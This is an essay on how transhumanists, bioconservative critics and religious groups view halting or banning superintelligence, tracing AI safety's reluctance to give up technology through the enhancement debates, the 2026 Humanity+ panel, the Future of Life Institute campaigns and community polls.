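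Better medicine could make it easier to delay AI. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, within five years, a treatment would reduce age-related decline by 90 per cent. A fifty-year delay would then expose people to no more risk of death than a delay of less than ten years does now. Life extension, which transhumanists wanted long before most of them worried about AI, would weaken one of their main reasons for building it quickly.

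### Ord and Hughes

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten over the next century. This was his highest estimate for any single source of risk, yet he opposed permanently giving up technological progress.

Ord has since questioned the case for speed as well. In a 2024 paper on the value of advancing progress, he considered what humanity gains if every later development comes a year earlier. If an outside event such as an asteroid would end human history on a fixed date, people gain an extra year at the highest level they ever reach. But if progress itself leads to the final disaster, the disaster also comes a year earlier, so people live through the same developments and have one year less overall. Ord concluded that nobody knows enough to assume that faster progress is good overall, and suggested focusing on which kinds of progress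 come first. His argument opposes general acceleration but doesn't settle whether governments should halt AI.

In his 2001 essay *Relinquishment or Regulation*, Hughes rejected Joy's proposal of relinquishment but wanted international regulation of technologies that might cause an apocalypse. By that reasoning, he could accept a pause if elected governments ran it and had a way to end it, but not a permanent ban, which would be relinquishment.

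### The reunion of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky, More, Sandberg and Vita-More debated AI online for Humanity+, the organisation that grew out of the World Transhumanist Association. In her invitation to the event, *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) complained that public argument had narrowed to total prohibition or unquestioned acceleration. Another transhumanist, Wood (2023), had similarly objected in *The rise of AI* that More wrote as though the only choices were to stop AI out of fear or rush to get its benefits.

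According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a detailed summary of the recording, Yudkowsky argued that building any superintelligence whose workings its makers could not see would end badly, even with a different training method. He had once hoped people could build a friendly AI from a clean design they understood. After watching how companies behaved, he doubted they could align even a completely transparent system.

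More was worried about the people who would die of ageing during a halt. He also thought that only a global authoritarian regime could enforce one, and that such a regime would itself be an existential threat to human freedom. He asked why many AIs with different training would all turn against people. Yudkowsky argued that giving an AI a thousand goals does not help if none of them is friendly to you. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that complicated goals are safe in themselves, but a weaker one to More, because a few powerful AIs that did care about people might restrain the others.

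Sandberg took a position between the two. He thought that nobody could prove an AI perfectly safe, but that several layers of imperfect protection might be enough. He compared them to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. He conceded that the layers would eventually fail, and said the practical question was whether people could add enough of them. He argued that nuclear weapons need control from above, while antivirus companies and friendly hackers contain computer viruses without it, and he thought AI might fall in between.

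Vita-More asked what would happen if a country ignored a treaty. Yudkowsky imagined North Korea defying an agreement between the United States and China not to build superintelligence. The United States and China would bomb North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons, because they feared AI more than nuclear weapons. Sandberg took the idea of a treaty seriously, since even dull bureaucratic agreements do a great deal to shape how countries behave. But he pointed out that AI is becoming smaller and more efficient, whereas enriching uranium requires huge facilities that inspectors can watch.

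The two came closest to agreement on uploading, which Sandberg has long championed. Yudkowsky imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads who would modify one of their number, study the result and proceed from there. This is safer than letting a single upload improve itself unsupervised, which had worried Bostrom in 2002. Yudkowsky had some hope for enhancing human intelligence because many people start out friendly, and others can tell whether an enhancement has worked. Mindplex reports that he remained sceptical about augmenting human brains by merging with AI. Merging would require AI that people could trust before they were any smarter.

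Vita-More wanted people and machines to adapt to each other, with people giving some weight to what the machines preferred. On her website, the Human+ AI Project criticises Yudkowsky for relying on metaphors such as the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. It says these metaphors leave out the feedback and oversight that shape real systems, and present a possible disaster as inevitable. The criticism of his certainty is reasonable, but oversight helps only while people can still correct the machine, and Yudkowsky's main fear is that they will lose that ability.

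Yudkowsky told the other panelists that they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". He was largely right, since nobody on the panel thought that people should stay as they are. But More gave great weight to the deaths a halt might cause and the freedom it might destroy, and in 2000 he had written that survival alone was not enough. Even if he and Yudkowsky agreed that superintelligence had a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, they might still disagree about whether to build it.

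## What the critics of enhancement say about AI

Yudkowsky, More and Sandberg disagree about AI, but all of them want people to be able to outgrow their biology. Of the four best-known writers who opposed that in the 2000s, only McKibben has clearly asked people to stop AI, although such critics might seem likely leaders of a movement against superintelligence. Fukuyama came to fear AI in 2025, Sandel worries mostly about work and community, and Kass seems to have published nothing substantial about it.

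### Fukuyama and McKibben

In early 2025 Fukuyama told the podcaster Joseph Walker, in *AGI and the Recommencement of History*, that he still thought biotechnology was a more fundamental challenge than AI, because it could alter human nature and not only behaviour. He expected AI to have huge consequences but declined to predict them, comparing the question to asking Edison about every future use of electricity. He thought the main issue would be power. People already let computers process information for them, and he suspected they would eventually let machines make life-and-death decisions too.

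By June he was more worried. In a column that RealClearBooks carried as *Delegation and Destruction* (2025), he wrote that he had "come to better appreciate the real dangers" as he learned more about AI. He discussed AI's existential threat to humanity in a related podcast episode, *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*. He drew his argument from the study of organisations, which all have to delegate authority, though a manager who gives subordinates more freedom has less control over what they do. Fukuyama expected people to delegate too much to machines.

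This has little to do with his old argument about a shared human essence. It would apply even if AI left human nature unchanged, and it is close to what AI safety researchers say about losing control. One reader at Persuasion, Jerry Kaplan, called talk of an existential threat "a wild exaggeration", since AI systems do not want anything. But a subordinate with too much authority can do great damage without malice. Kaplan's doubts about whether the damage could amount to extinction are harder to answer, because the problem of delegation explains how people might lose control of a machine but not how everyone would die.

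Fukuyama also doubts that superintelligence would be as useful as its builders expect. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2025), he criticised Silicon Valley's worship of very clever people and argued that AI cannot build a new society by itself. He had told Walker that political judgement depends on experience and local knowledge, so a policy that works in China may fail in India. Bostrom's 2002 case for building superintelligence early relied partly on the advice it could give governments, which Fukuyama would not expect to be very useful.

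He does not seem to have called for a ban. *We Need an AI Regulator*, a 2026 column at Persuasion that appears to be his, proposes in its title the kind of remedy he wanted for biotechnology. One reader replied that if democracies approve AI models in advance and license their makers, they may come to govern like the authoritarian states they fear.

McKibben had less to reconsider, because *Enough* had already covered intelligent machines. His fullest statement on today's AI is *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient*, from March 2023, when the first open letter calling for a pause was circulating. In it he took the risk of extinction seriously, and wrote that a tenth of the people inventing these systems think AI might wipe out the species. His figure seems to come from a survey by Grace's group AI Impacts, whose results were more alarming. The median answer to one of its questions was a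 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

McKibben asked why anyone was in a hurry. Enthusiasts often cited protein folding, because an AI program had worked out the shapes of proteins much faster than laboratory scientists could. He replied that without AI, researchers might have needed another generation or two and some patients would have died waiting for a drug, but that it was still "mathematically sound" to put avoiding extinction first.

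Whether the mathematics is sound depends on what AI would achieve. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 1.6 billion people die in thirty years. If AI could save half of them, a thirty-year delay would lead to roughly as many deaths as a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone now alive. McKibben was thinking of drugs for particular diseases, which would save far fewer people, whereas Bostrom assumes an end to ageing in his models. Counting future generations would also favour McKibben.

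The rest of McKibben's argument does not depend on AI being dangerous. "Humans are good enough", he wrote, and their limits are part of what makes them human. He argued that a person who gets a computer to draw for her misses the pleasure of working at the edge of her ability, as a runner would if she drove the marathon course. He supported the proposed six-month pause, but he also wanted people to try to shut the technology down. In the same week, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to bomb rogue data centres. McKibben asked only for "peaceful means", but his objection, unlike Yudkowsky's, would still apply if AI were made safe.

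### Sandel, Kass and a new council

Sandel's recent arguments about AI come mainly from his work on merit and markets. In the Center for Humane Technology podcast *Is AI Productivity Worth Our Humanity?* (2025), he argued that an economy of AI-driven abundance could deepen inequality and leave society hollow. He also asked what would happen to people's dignity if nobody needed their work. In *Reclaiming Democracy From the Market* (March 2026), he and the economist Daron Acemoglu discussed how to revive democracy. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Michael Sandel Interview in Project Syndicate*, the two put much of the blame for political disillusionment on inequality and market values. Sandel does not seem to have taken a public position on extinction or on banning superintelligence.

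Kass is now in his late eighties, and others have applied his ideas to AI. In February 2026 the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington where he is an emeritus fellow, launched a Council on AI Ethics modelled on the bioethics council he had chaired. M. Anthony Mills, who leads the new council, had earlier called for a presidential one in *A President's Council on Artificial Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis. Two of the AI council's 19 members, Yuval Levin and O. Carter Snead, had worked for Kass's council. A third, Ari Schulman, had co-written one of the 2011 essays against Friendly AI.

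The council's founding document, *Offloading Ourselves*, by Boyd, Drexel and Elmore, borrows Kass's phrase "the wisdom of repugnance". It treats ordinary people's unease as a starting point for reflection, though it says gut feelings "may provoke more than they prove". In one of its cases, a churchgoer finds a sermon flat and learns that the pastor had an AI write it. In another, a twice-divorced woman of 66 is happy with a chatbot boyfriend, partly because she can turn him off.

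The document compares AI companions to the statue in Ovid's story of Pygmalion, a sculptor who avoided real women and carved an ideal one. A companion tuned to please never resists its user. Sandel objects to designing children on very similar grounds, arguing that they ought to arrive "unbidden". His objection may apply better to companions, since a designed child would still grow up with a will of her own.

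Kass never found a general test for telling wise repugnance from ordinary repugnance, and the council has the same difficulty. Boyd and colleagues describe a blind student who uses delivery robots so that she no longer has to rely on other people's kindness for meals. They feel some unease at a society that would rather send a robot than help her, but admit that it would seem churlish to refuse her the robots. Their unease leads them to question the robots, but they settle the question by considering her independence.

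The critics mention existential risk but spend more time on the "subtler risk" that people will survive and forget what they have lost. They suggest that an AI would not need to kill anyone if it led enough people to withdraw from human company and stop raising families. They take no position on how society as a whole should respond to AI.

### Pope Leo and other religious critics

The Catholic Church objected to enhancement long before it said much about AI. In 2008 the Vatican rejected genetic engineering for enhancement in the instruction *Dignitas Personae*, partly because it believed that trying to create a new type of human being showed a wish to take the Creator's place.

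Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), in May 2026. Vanden Heuvel (2026), in *From Universities to the Vatican, the AI Backlash Can't Be Ignored*, reports that the pope called for regulation of the technology industry. Persico (2026), in *What the Pope Is Telling Us*, argues that the encyclical is less about AI than about human beings, and whether they are anything more than very smart machines.

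That question also bears on transhumanism, because someone who thinks a person is more than a smart machine has reason to doubt that a copy of her mind in a computer would be her. Persico adds that if human worth depends on intelligence alone, an AI could have a greater claim to dignity than people have. Fukuyama had used the same reasoning in *Our Posthuman Future* to show that reason alone could not be the basis of equal rights. This is a good argument against ranking beings by intelligence, but it does not show that an AI could have no dignity. Hughes, who based rights on thought, feeling and conscience together, could accept the argument.

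Some religious critics go further than Leo's call for regulation. The theologian Charles Camosy said in August 2025 that it was "not too late" to put the genie back in the bottle, according to Catholic News Agency's *Catholic bioethics expert on AI* (2025). William Hurlbut, who served on the President's Council under Kass, discussed genetic engineering, AI and transhumanism together in his lecture *Human Nature and the Challenges of Our Advancing Technologies* (2025).

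Joe Allen, a writer on the populist right, has made a career of opposing both transhumanism and advanced AI. He covers transhumanism for *War Room*, the programme hosted by Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and published *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* in 2023. He treats transhumanism as a rival religion whose believers hope to build their own god.

### One campaign, several motives

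The Future of Life Institute brought many of these critics together with AI safety researchers. This is a little surprising, since Bostrom was among the institute's early advisers. On 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), it released a statement of a single sentence. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which governments should not lift before two conditions hold:

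1. There is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
2. There is "strong public buy-in".

The first signatories, whom the institute lists in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), had little else in common. They included:

- the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell
- Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, along with Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser
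- the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, a papal adviser on AI
- Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff
- Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland
- Acemoglu, Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson, and Prince Harry and Meghan.

More than 71,000 people have since signed, about 5,000 of them through a separate petition.

In January 2026 the institute gathered religious groups, trade unions, and conservative and progressive organisations in New Orleans to agree on a longer text. It invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told The Verge (2026) that it left companies out because they tended to dominate such meetings through their size and money.

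The coalition published the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), in March. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed it. Its 33 principles include a ban on legal personhood for AI, mandatory off-switches, and criminal penalties for executives in some cases. The coalition warns in the preamble that "an influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself". At the launch, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". The quotation comes from the institute's own announcement, Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), which also describes an advertising campaign in five states with a budget of up to $8 million.

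Other ties are more personal. *Offloading Ourselves* was written mainly by Brian Boyd, the Future of Life Institute's liaison to religious groups in the United States. In June 2026 Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, published *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* in Persuasion. ControlAI advertised the magazine as the home of Fukuyama's column, though that does not mean Fukuyama agrees with the proposal.

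### If superintelligence could be made safe

The allies agree about what to do while nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, but several of their comments on the October statement suggest that they would disagree once somebody did. Bengio described the research that people need "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he treated it as something people might rightly build. Russell said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz titled his response *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

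Johnnie Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines "not only unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary". Proving the machines safe would answer only his first objection, unless danger is his sole reason for calling their creation immoral. The division between believers and scientists is not clear-cut. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who is not religious, also called superintelligence "completely unnecessary", while Kim, who leads the National Association of Evangelicals, objected to building it "without clear and morally informed parameters".

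Trade unions have their own reason to keep objecting, because even a superintelligence that obeyed every instruction could do everybody's job. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, supported the spirit of the declaration but added that work is "an essential element of human dignity". McKibben's concern was similar. He thought a machine that made potatoes would take away the purpose of his neighbour's work.

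The October statement is compatible with all these views. It sets conditions for lifting the ban, but does not say that governments ever will lift it. Under its second condition, public support, McKibben could campaign to keep the ban even if every scientist considered a superintelligence safe. The statement does not explain how to measure public support, or whether Americans could give it on behalf of the rest of the world.

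As its first condition, the declaration asks for a consensus that superintelligence "can be done safely", whereas the statement requires a consensus that it "will be". The declaration's condition is weaker because a careless company might build a dangerous system even after careful researchers had learned how to build a safe one.

The declaration is stricter in other respects. It says nobody should design AI systems "such that they deserve personhood". Yudkowsky has hoped for superintelligences that care about one another and have fun, and such beings would probably deserve personhood. This principle would permanently forbid building them, however safe they were.

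The allies might also quarrel long before anyone proved superintelligence safe. Yudkowsky and Soares want scientists to use a halt to make some people much more intelligent, while the declaration's preamble condemns altering humanity in the same phrase as replacing it. Yudkowsky and Soares have offered to leave human enhancement out of a treaty, which would keep the alliance together for a while. But they could not leave it out forever, because their plan needs the enhanced researchers to solve alignment.

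### Is the older resistance over?

Milan Ćirković is a Serbian astronomer who once edited a book on global catastrophes with Bostrom. In *The penalty of Adams* (2026), he argues that bioconservative resistance of the kind associated with Kass and Fukuyama is "mostly over" and that hostility to transhumanism now comes from "a wholly different worldview". He cites two recent books as evidence. In *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), the critic Adam Kirsch warns that radical environmentalists and transhumanists both look forward to a world without humans. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker attacks Silicon Valley's plans for AI and space, along with the study of existential risk.

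Two books are not enough to show that a movement has ended, and the events of 2026 are strong evidence that it has not. A think tank has set up a new version of Kass's council, with his idea of repugnance as its starting point. Hundreds of organisations have signed a text against altering humanity. The Pope has written an encyclical on what is distinctive about human beings. The journal accepted Ćirković's essay in March 2026, too early for him to consider most of this.

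He also misclassifies McKibben, naming him among the "usual suspects" of ecological extremism in a discussion of people who see humanity as a threat to the planet. McKibben wants to keep human beings as they are because he thinks so highly of them.

Ćirković is right that the leading figures have changed their arguments. Fukuyama's case against AI is about delegation and Sandel's is mostly about work, and neither depends on a theory of human nature. Many of AI's newer critics care about jobs, children's safety or the power of a few companies, and would not see themselves as followers of Kass.

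His claim is also more plausible when applied to enhancement itself. American companies sell predictions of embryos' intelligence, and no campaign against them has attracted a coalition like the one that opposes superintelligence. Kass's arguments have found a new audience mainly because of chatbots, which he seems to have written little about.

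## Did the enhancement debate cause AI safety's attitude to giving up technology?

The founders of AI safety argued with Joy, Kass and Fukuyama in the 2000s, and most of them still think it would be a tragedy if nobody ever built superintelligence. It doesn't follow that the debate gave them this view. They may have taken the transhumanist side because they already held it. They may have reached it by thinking about arms races, or absorbed it from the technology industry. Each explanation predicts something different:

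| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The debate taught the founders to distrust calls to give up a technology. | Their resistance appears or hardens during the debate, they reuse its arguments, and people who took no part are readier to give up AI. |
| They brought the attitude with them, from the Extropians or from utilitarian ethics. | Their circle held it before the debate, and they keep it when they change their minds about the danger. |
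| They worked it out from the likely results of races and failed bans. | They change it when their estimates change, and they would not regret a ban that worked. |
| They shared the technology industry's outlook or needed its money. | It is strongest among people who build AI or depend on the industry, whatever they think of enhancement. |

Attitudes to delaying AI and to giving up superintelligence forever may also have different causes. In 2001 Yudkowsky opposed even a delay to AI. He has since changed his mind about that, but he still wants superintelligence eventually.

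### The order of events

Much of the founders' case against giving up technology is older than the best-known books against enhancement. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler concluded that people could not rely on suppressing nanotechnology. Yudkowsky made his calculation about relinquishment in April 2001, seven months before Bush formally created Kass's council. Bostrom's paper on existential risks appeared in March 2002, shortly before Fukuyama's *Our Posthuman Future*. McKibben's book and Sandel's essay came later. Kass's 1997 essay on cloning was early enough to influence Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but it has little to do with extinction or arms races.

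Joy provoked AI safety's founders, but he mainly feared extinction. The arguments they still use against stopping AI come largely from the replies to him. In 2026 Bostrom warned that a pause might move AI work into military laboratories, much as Kurzweil had warned in 2000 that a ban would drive research underground. The Reversal Test did come directly from the argument with the bioconservatives, but hardly anyone in AI safety seems to have used it against a pause.

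The hope of a posthuman future is older than any of these people. In *Cosmos-Politanism*, the historians Bell and Taillandier trace it to Britain after the First World War, where the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal wanted scientists to take control of human evolution and expected them eventually to create posthuman beings who would colonise the solar system. Both men were socialists, and Bernal was a Marxist, so this hope did not depend on Californian libertarianism.

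In *Staring into the Singularity*, Taillandier (2021) studied mostly American sources from the 1960s onwards and found several ideas of how posthumans might arise, all of which combined continuity with radical change. In a related chapter, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, she treats the effort to reduce existential risk as one of the stories transhumanists have told about the posthuman future. On this account, people like Bostrom were still transhumanists when they began to warn about extinction, and were protecting what transhumanism had promised.

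### What the founders brought with them

The Extropians' politics explain less of AI safety's attitude to giving up technology than their hopes do. In the early 1990s, More rejected nearly every political institution and thought markets could replace most of what states did. Bell and Taillandier point out that Bostrom departed sharply from this view. He wanted states to coordinate against existential risks, and in 2002 he was willing to override national sovereignty if necessary to prevent humanity's destruction. He kept the Extropians' aim of becoming posthuman but dropped their hostility to government. More's present objections to a halt are closer to the Extropians' early politics.

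Bell and Taillandier also credit Bostrom's institute at Oxford with helping bring utilitarian ideas into transhumanism. Utilitarian reasoning, at least when it counts future people equally, leads to almost exactly AI safety's current attitude. Bostrom set out the argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Gleiberman quotes his estimate that colonising the nearby galaxies one second sooner would make room for more than 10²⁹ additional human lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing existential risk matters far more than speed.

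If people could use the resources of space for a billion years, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of the total, as much as a delay of ten million years would lose. Permanently giving up the technology needed to reach space would lose nearly all of it. Someone who reasons this way should accept almost any delay that makes survival more likely, but should strongly oppose a permanent one.

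Yudkowsky's institute was using similar language before Bostrom's paper appeared. In 2002 it told donors, in a passage Gleiberman quotes, that the Singularity would bring "the largest possible amount of real good to the greatest number of people". Ord came to existential risk through moral philosophy and work on making charity more effective, and he also opposes permanently giving up technological progress. His example suggests that someone can hold this view without having been an Extropian or having quarrelled with Kass.

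Gleiberman's own explanation is that transhumanists took up safety to win respectability. She relies partly on a 2002 essay in which Hughes urged them to concentrate on making new technologies safe. Hughes's advice may have affected how transhumanists presented themselves, but it came too late to explain why the two people who matter most here, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, were worried. Yudkowsky had published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, and Bostrom was already writing about existential risks that year.

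### When the estimates changed

If strategic reasoning explains the founders' reluctance to delay AI, they should have become less reluctant as their estimates changed. Yudkowsky became less reluctant once he decided that safety would be far harder than he had thought in 2001. Leitl hoped to see people uploaded but had favoured waiting all along, so being a transhumanist did not determine whether someone thought a delay would help.

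But strategy can't explain why MIRI and Bostrom would both consider a successful ban a tragedy. Secret laboratories and rival countries are reasons to expect a ban to fail, so a person with no other objection should be relieved if everyone obeyed it. MIRI and Bostrom have kept this judgement for twenty years despite large changes to their estimates, so it probably comes from their values.

The debate may have made some founders more reluctant than others to give up technology, but the evidence is weak because it comes from so few people. Bostrom wrote far more against the bioconservatives than Yudkowsky did, and he is now more wary of halting AI. But Yudkowsky also thinks AI is much more dangerous than Bostrom does, which is enough to explain why he is more eager to stop it. Ord co-wrote the Reversal Test and has since questioned the case for faster progress, which makes him a counterexample.

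### How enhancement helped to pay for AI safety

The Future of Humanity Institute is the best place to look for a direct effect, because the same few people worked there on enhancement and then on AI. Its founding depended partly on luck. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom heard from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in enhancement, that the information technology entrepreneur James Martin planned to fund research at Oxford on the future. Bostrom made his case to the university's fundraisers. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, a small part of which paid for the institute's first three years.

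The Future of Humanity Institute's first major project was ENHANCE, a study of the ethics and social effects of human enhancement that the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that he and his colleagues tried to produce what the funders required while protecting time for the questions that really interested them. The institute had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg also quotes a defence of the institute posted on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people in AI safety, which complained that a shortage of unrestricted money forced the institute's staff to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work.

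Bostrom and Sandberg had been transhumanists for years, and Sandberg writes that the institute never regarded the present human condition as the best possible. But around 2010 they largely moved on from enhancement because, according to Sandberg, existential risk and AI seemed more urgent and the academic debate over enhancement had settled into fairly fixed positions. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*. The institute hired its first technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012.

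The controversy over enhancement helped to create an institution that later studied AI, whether or not it changed what anyone believed. The EU might not have paid philosophers to study enhancement if nobody had been arguing about it, and Bostrom might not have heard about Martin's plans in time without his connection to Savulescu. The institute also started the group blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, and LessWrong later grew out of it.

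Its accounts are awkward for anyone who thinks the technology industry bought the founders' opinions. Sandberg breaks down the funding from 2005 to 2016 as follows:

- 60 per cent came from the Oxford school that Martin had endowed.
- 20 per cent came from Amlin, a reinsurance company that wanted help with the risks of relying on shared models of catastrophes.
- 20 per cent came from private donors.

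These figures seem to leave out the EU project. Martin had made his money in information technology, but he thought of this as a "make or break century" and was not a typical industry optimist. The largest sums came after *Superintelligence* had made Bostrom famous. Researchers at the institute received $1.8 million in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, whose grants Elon Musk had funded. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by a co-founder of Facebook, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. By then Bostrom had been arguing against permanent bans for more than fifteen years.

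Industry money may have had more influence on which opinions prospered later. In October 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, wrote that the AI safety community had split into two camps, one of which wanted to race to superintelligence "safely". *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, which quoted him, complained that most of the money and power in effective altruism was on that side. This is plausible, since many people in the movement work for AI companies or hope to. But technology fortunes have also funded the other side. Tegmark's institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, received its largest donation from Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

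### People who came to AI risk another way

If the enhancement debate were the main cause, AI scientists who took no part in it should be more willing to give up superintelligence permanently. Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the obvious people to check, since none of them came to AI safety through transhumanism. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Hinton and Bengio did much of the work that made today's neural networks possible.

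In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell cited scientists' long refusal to alter human embryos as evidence that people can control research, which is almost the opposite of the lesson the transhumanists drew from biology. But his book is about how to build AI that stays uncertain about what people want and therefore defers to them. Bengio signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and now leads an organisation trying to design AI that does not pursue goals of its own.

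Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger of AI. He did not sign that year's letter because he thought other countries would carry on if Americans stopped. Yudkowsky had made much the same argument in 2001, but Hinton reached it without a transhumanist past. All three signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence, which calls for a ban that could later be lifted.

All three have supported restraint without asking for permanent renunciation, which is strong evidence that the enhancement debate was not a necessary cause of this attitude. Unlike Bostrom and MIRI, none of them seems to have made a point of saying that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy. Transhumanism may do more to explain how strongly the founders felt than to explain the policy they supported.

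The comparison has two weaknesses. These scientists were not completely independent of the founders. Russell, for example, gave the keynote at a conference that Bostrom's institute hosted in Oxford in September 2013. They had also spent their working lives trying to build intelligent machines, which could have made them reluctant to say that nobody should ever do so. In 2015 Hinton told *The New Yorker* that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people, but that he continued his research because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

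That remark is the best evidence for the last explanation in the table, though Hinton was describing a scientist's curiosity more than an industry's interests. People with neither a transhumanist past nor a career in AI, such as McKibben and some of the religious critics, have found it easier to object even to safe superintelligence. But they also had other reasons to object, so their example can't show how much a career in AI matters.

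### What the polls can show

Two small polls of people connected with AI safety have included the option of never building advanced AI. In August 2025 about 30 people voted in *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* on LessWrong, where they could agree or disagree with each of a long list of positions. "Pause AI now if it is done globally" had the most support, and "Never build AGI (Stop AI)" met strong opposition. Shutting AI down "for decades until something changes radically, such as genetic enhancement of intelligence" had only moderate support. That wording evidently relies on readers seeing genetic enhancement as a natural way for a halt to end.

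A parallel poll on the EA Forum, *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, asked people to place themselves on a line from accelerating AI everywhere to never building AGI. The 39 votes divided like this:

| Position | Share |
|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% |
| Pause now in some form | 26% |
| Pause after a particular event or threshold | 21% |
| Other regulation | 31% |
| No regulation or subsidy | 5% |
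| Accelerate AI in a safer American laboratory | 5% |

The 13 per cent is about five people. Both polls drew on whoever happened to see them, and both asked about AGI, which someone might accept while still wanting people to give up superintelligence. The results suggest that supporting a pause is respectable in these circles and supporting permanent renunciation is unusual, but they can't show why.

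Another survey had a better sample but less relevant questions. In February 2026 the organisers of a meeting of leaders in existential risk and AI safety surveyed the attendees, 59 of whom let them publish their answers. According to *Survey of AI safety leaders*, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent. The questions about priorities had no separate category for a pause, which one respondent objected to. A critic of the survey estimated that the people invited represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking on these subjects.

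One person commented that they would not count it as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, "even if humans as they exist today aren't around". Another distinguished losing control to AI from deliberately empowering a successor species that kept many of our values. That distinction would be unlikely to reassure Kass or McKibben. These comments show that some leaders of the field still hope for a good posthuman future, though two comments cannot show how common that hope is.

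Surveys of LessWrong's readers have been much larger. *2014 Survey Results* reports 1,503 respondents, and the survey behind *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* included questions about genetic engineering and cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. But most readers do not work in AI safety. Yudkowsky's essays also attracted many of them to the site, so high support for enhancement among readers would fit at least three of the four explanations.

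### How newcomers learn the attitude

Most people now in AI safety are too young to have taken part in the debate with Kass. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the field shapes its members. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows online forums and eventually takes a job at an AI company. They argue that career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold the community together and spread its ideas. The foundational ideas, they say, are effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

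Transhumanism is not on that list, but a student could absorb one of its judgements from the concept of existential risk. Bostrom puts permanent stagnation in the same category as extinction, so a student who learns the term from him could conclude that giving up superintelligence for ever would be a disaster without having heard of the enhancement debate. This is an inference from Ahmed and colleagues' account, as they did not study attitudes to renunciation. If it is right, the views of the 2000s still influence even people who would not call themselves transhumanists.

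Hostile critics describe the connection more crudely. When the Oxford institute closed, *End of the Future of Humanity*, an article in Biopolitical Times, called longtermism, effective altruism, enhancement and transhumanism "an interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies". The Center for Genetics and Society, a longtime opponent of the transhumanists, published the article on its website. Émile Torres and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru similarly claim that these movements share one ideology. The movements do share members, but people in them disagree about whether to halt AI or speed it up, so a common ideology could not by itself explain anyone's view of a pause.

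### Were the founders merely being reflexive?

Some insiders think this identity delayed support for a pause. In her 2022 essay on slowing AI down, Grace argued that favouring technology does not mean favouring every technology. If AGI would probably destroy the world, she wrote, leaving it out of one's utopia is about as Luddite as leaving out radioactive toothpaste. Her argument suggests that some of her colleagues feared looking like Luddites. Holly Elmore, who came from effective altruism and leads the campaign group PauseAI US, has also blamed the field's attachment to technology for its slowness to ask for a pause.

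"Reflexive" is a fair description of people who dismissed a pause without considering it, as Grace thought many had, but not of the founders. Yudkowsky published his figures, defended them against Leitl in public, and later changed his mind. Bostrom distinguished technologies that an imperfect ban could contain from those it could not. Their estimates were often poor, but other people could check their reasoning and disagree with it.

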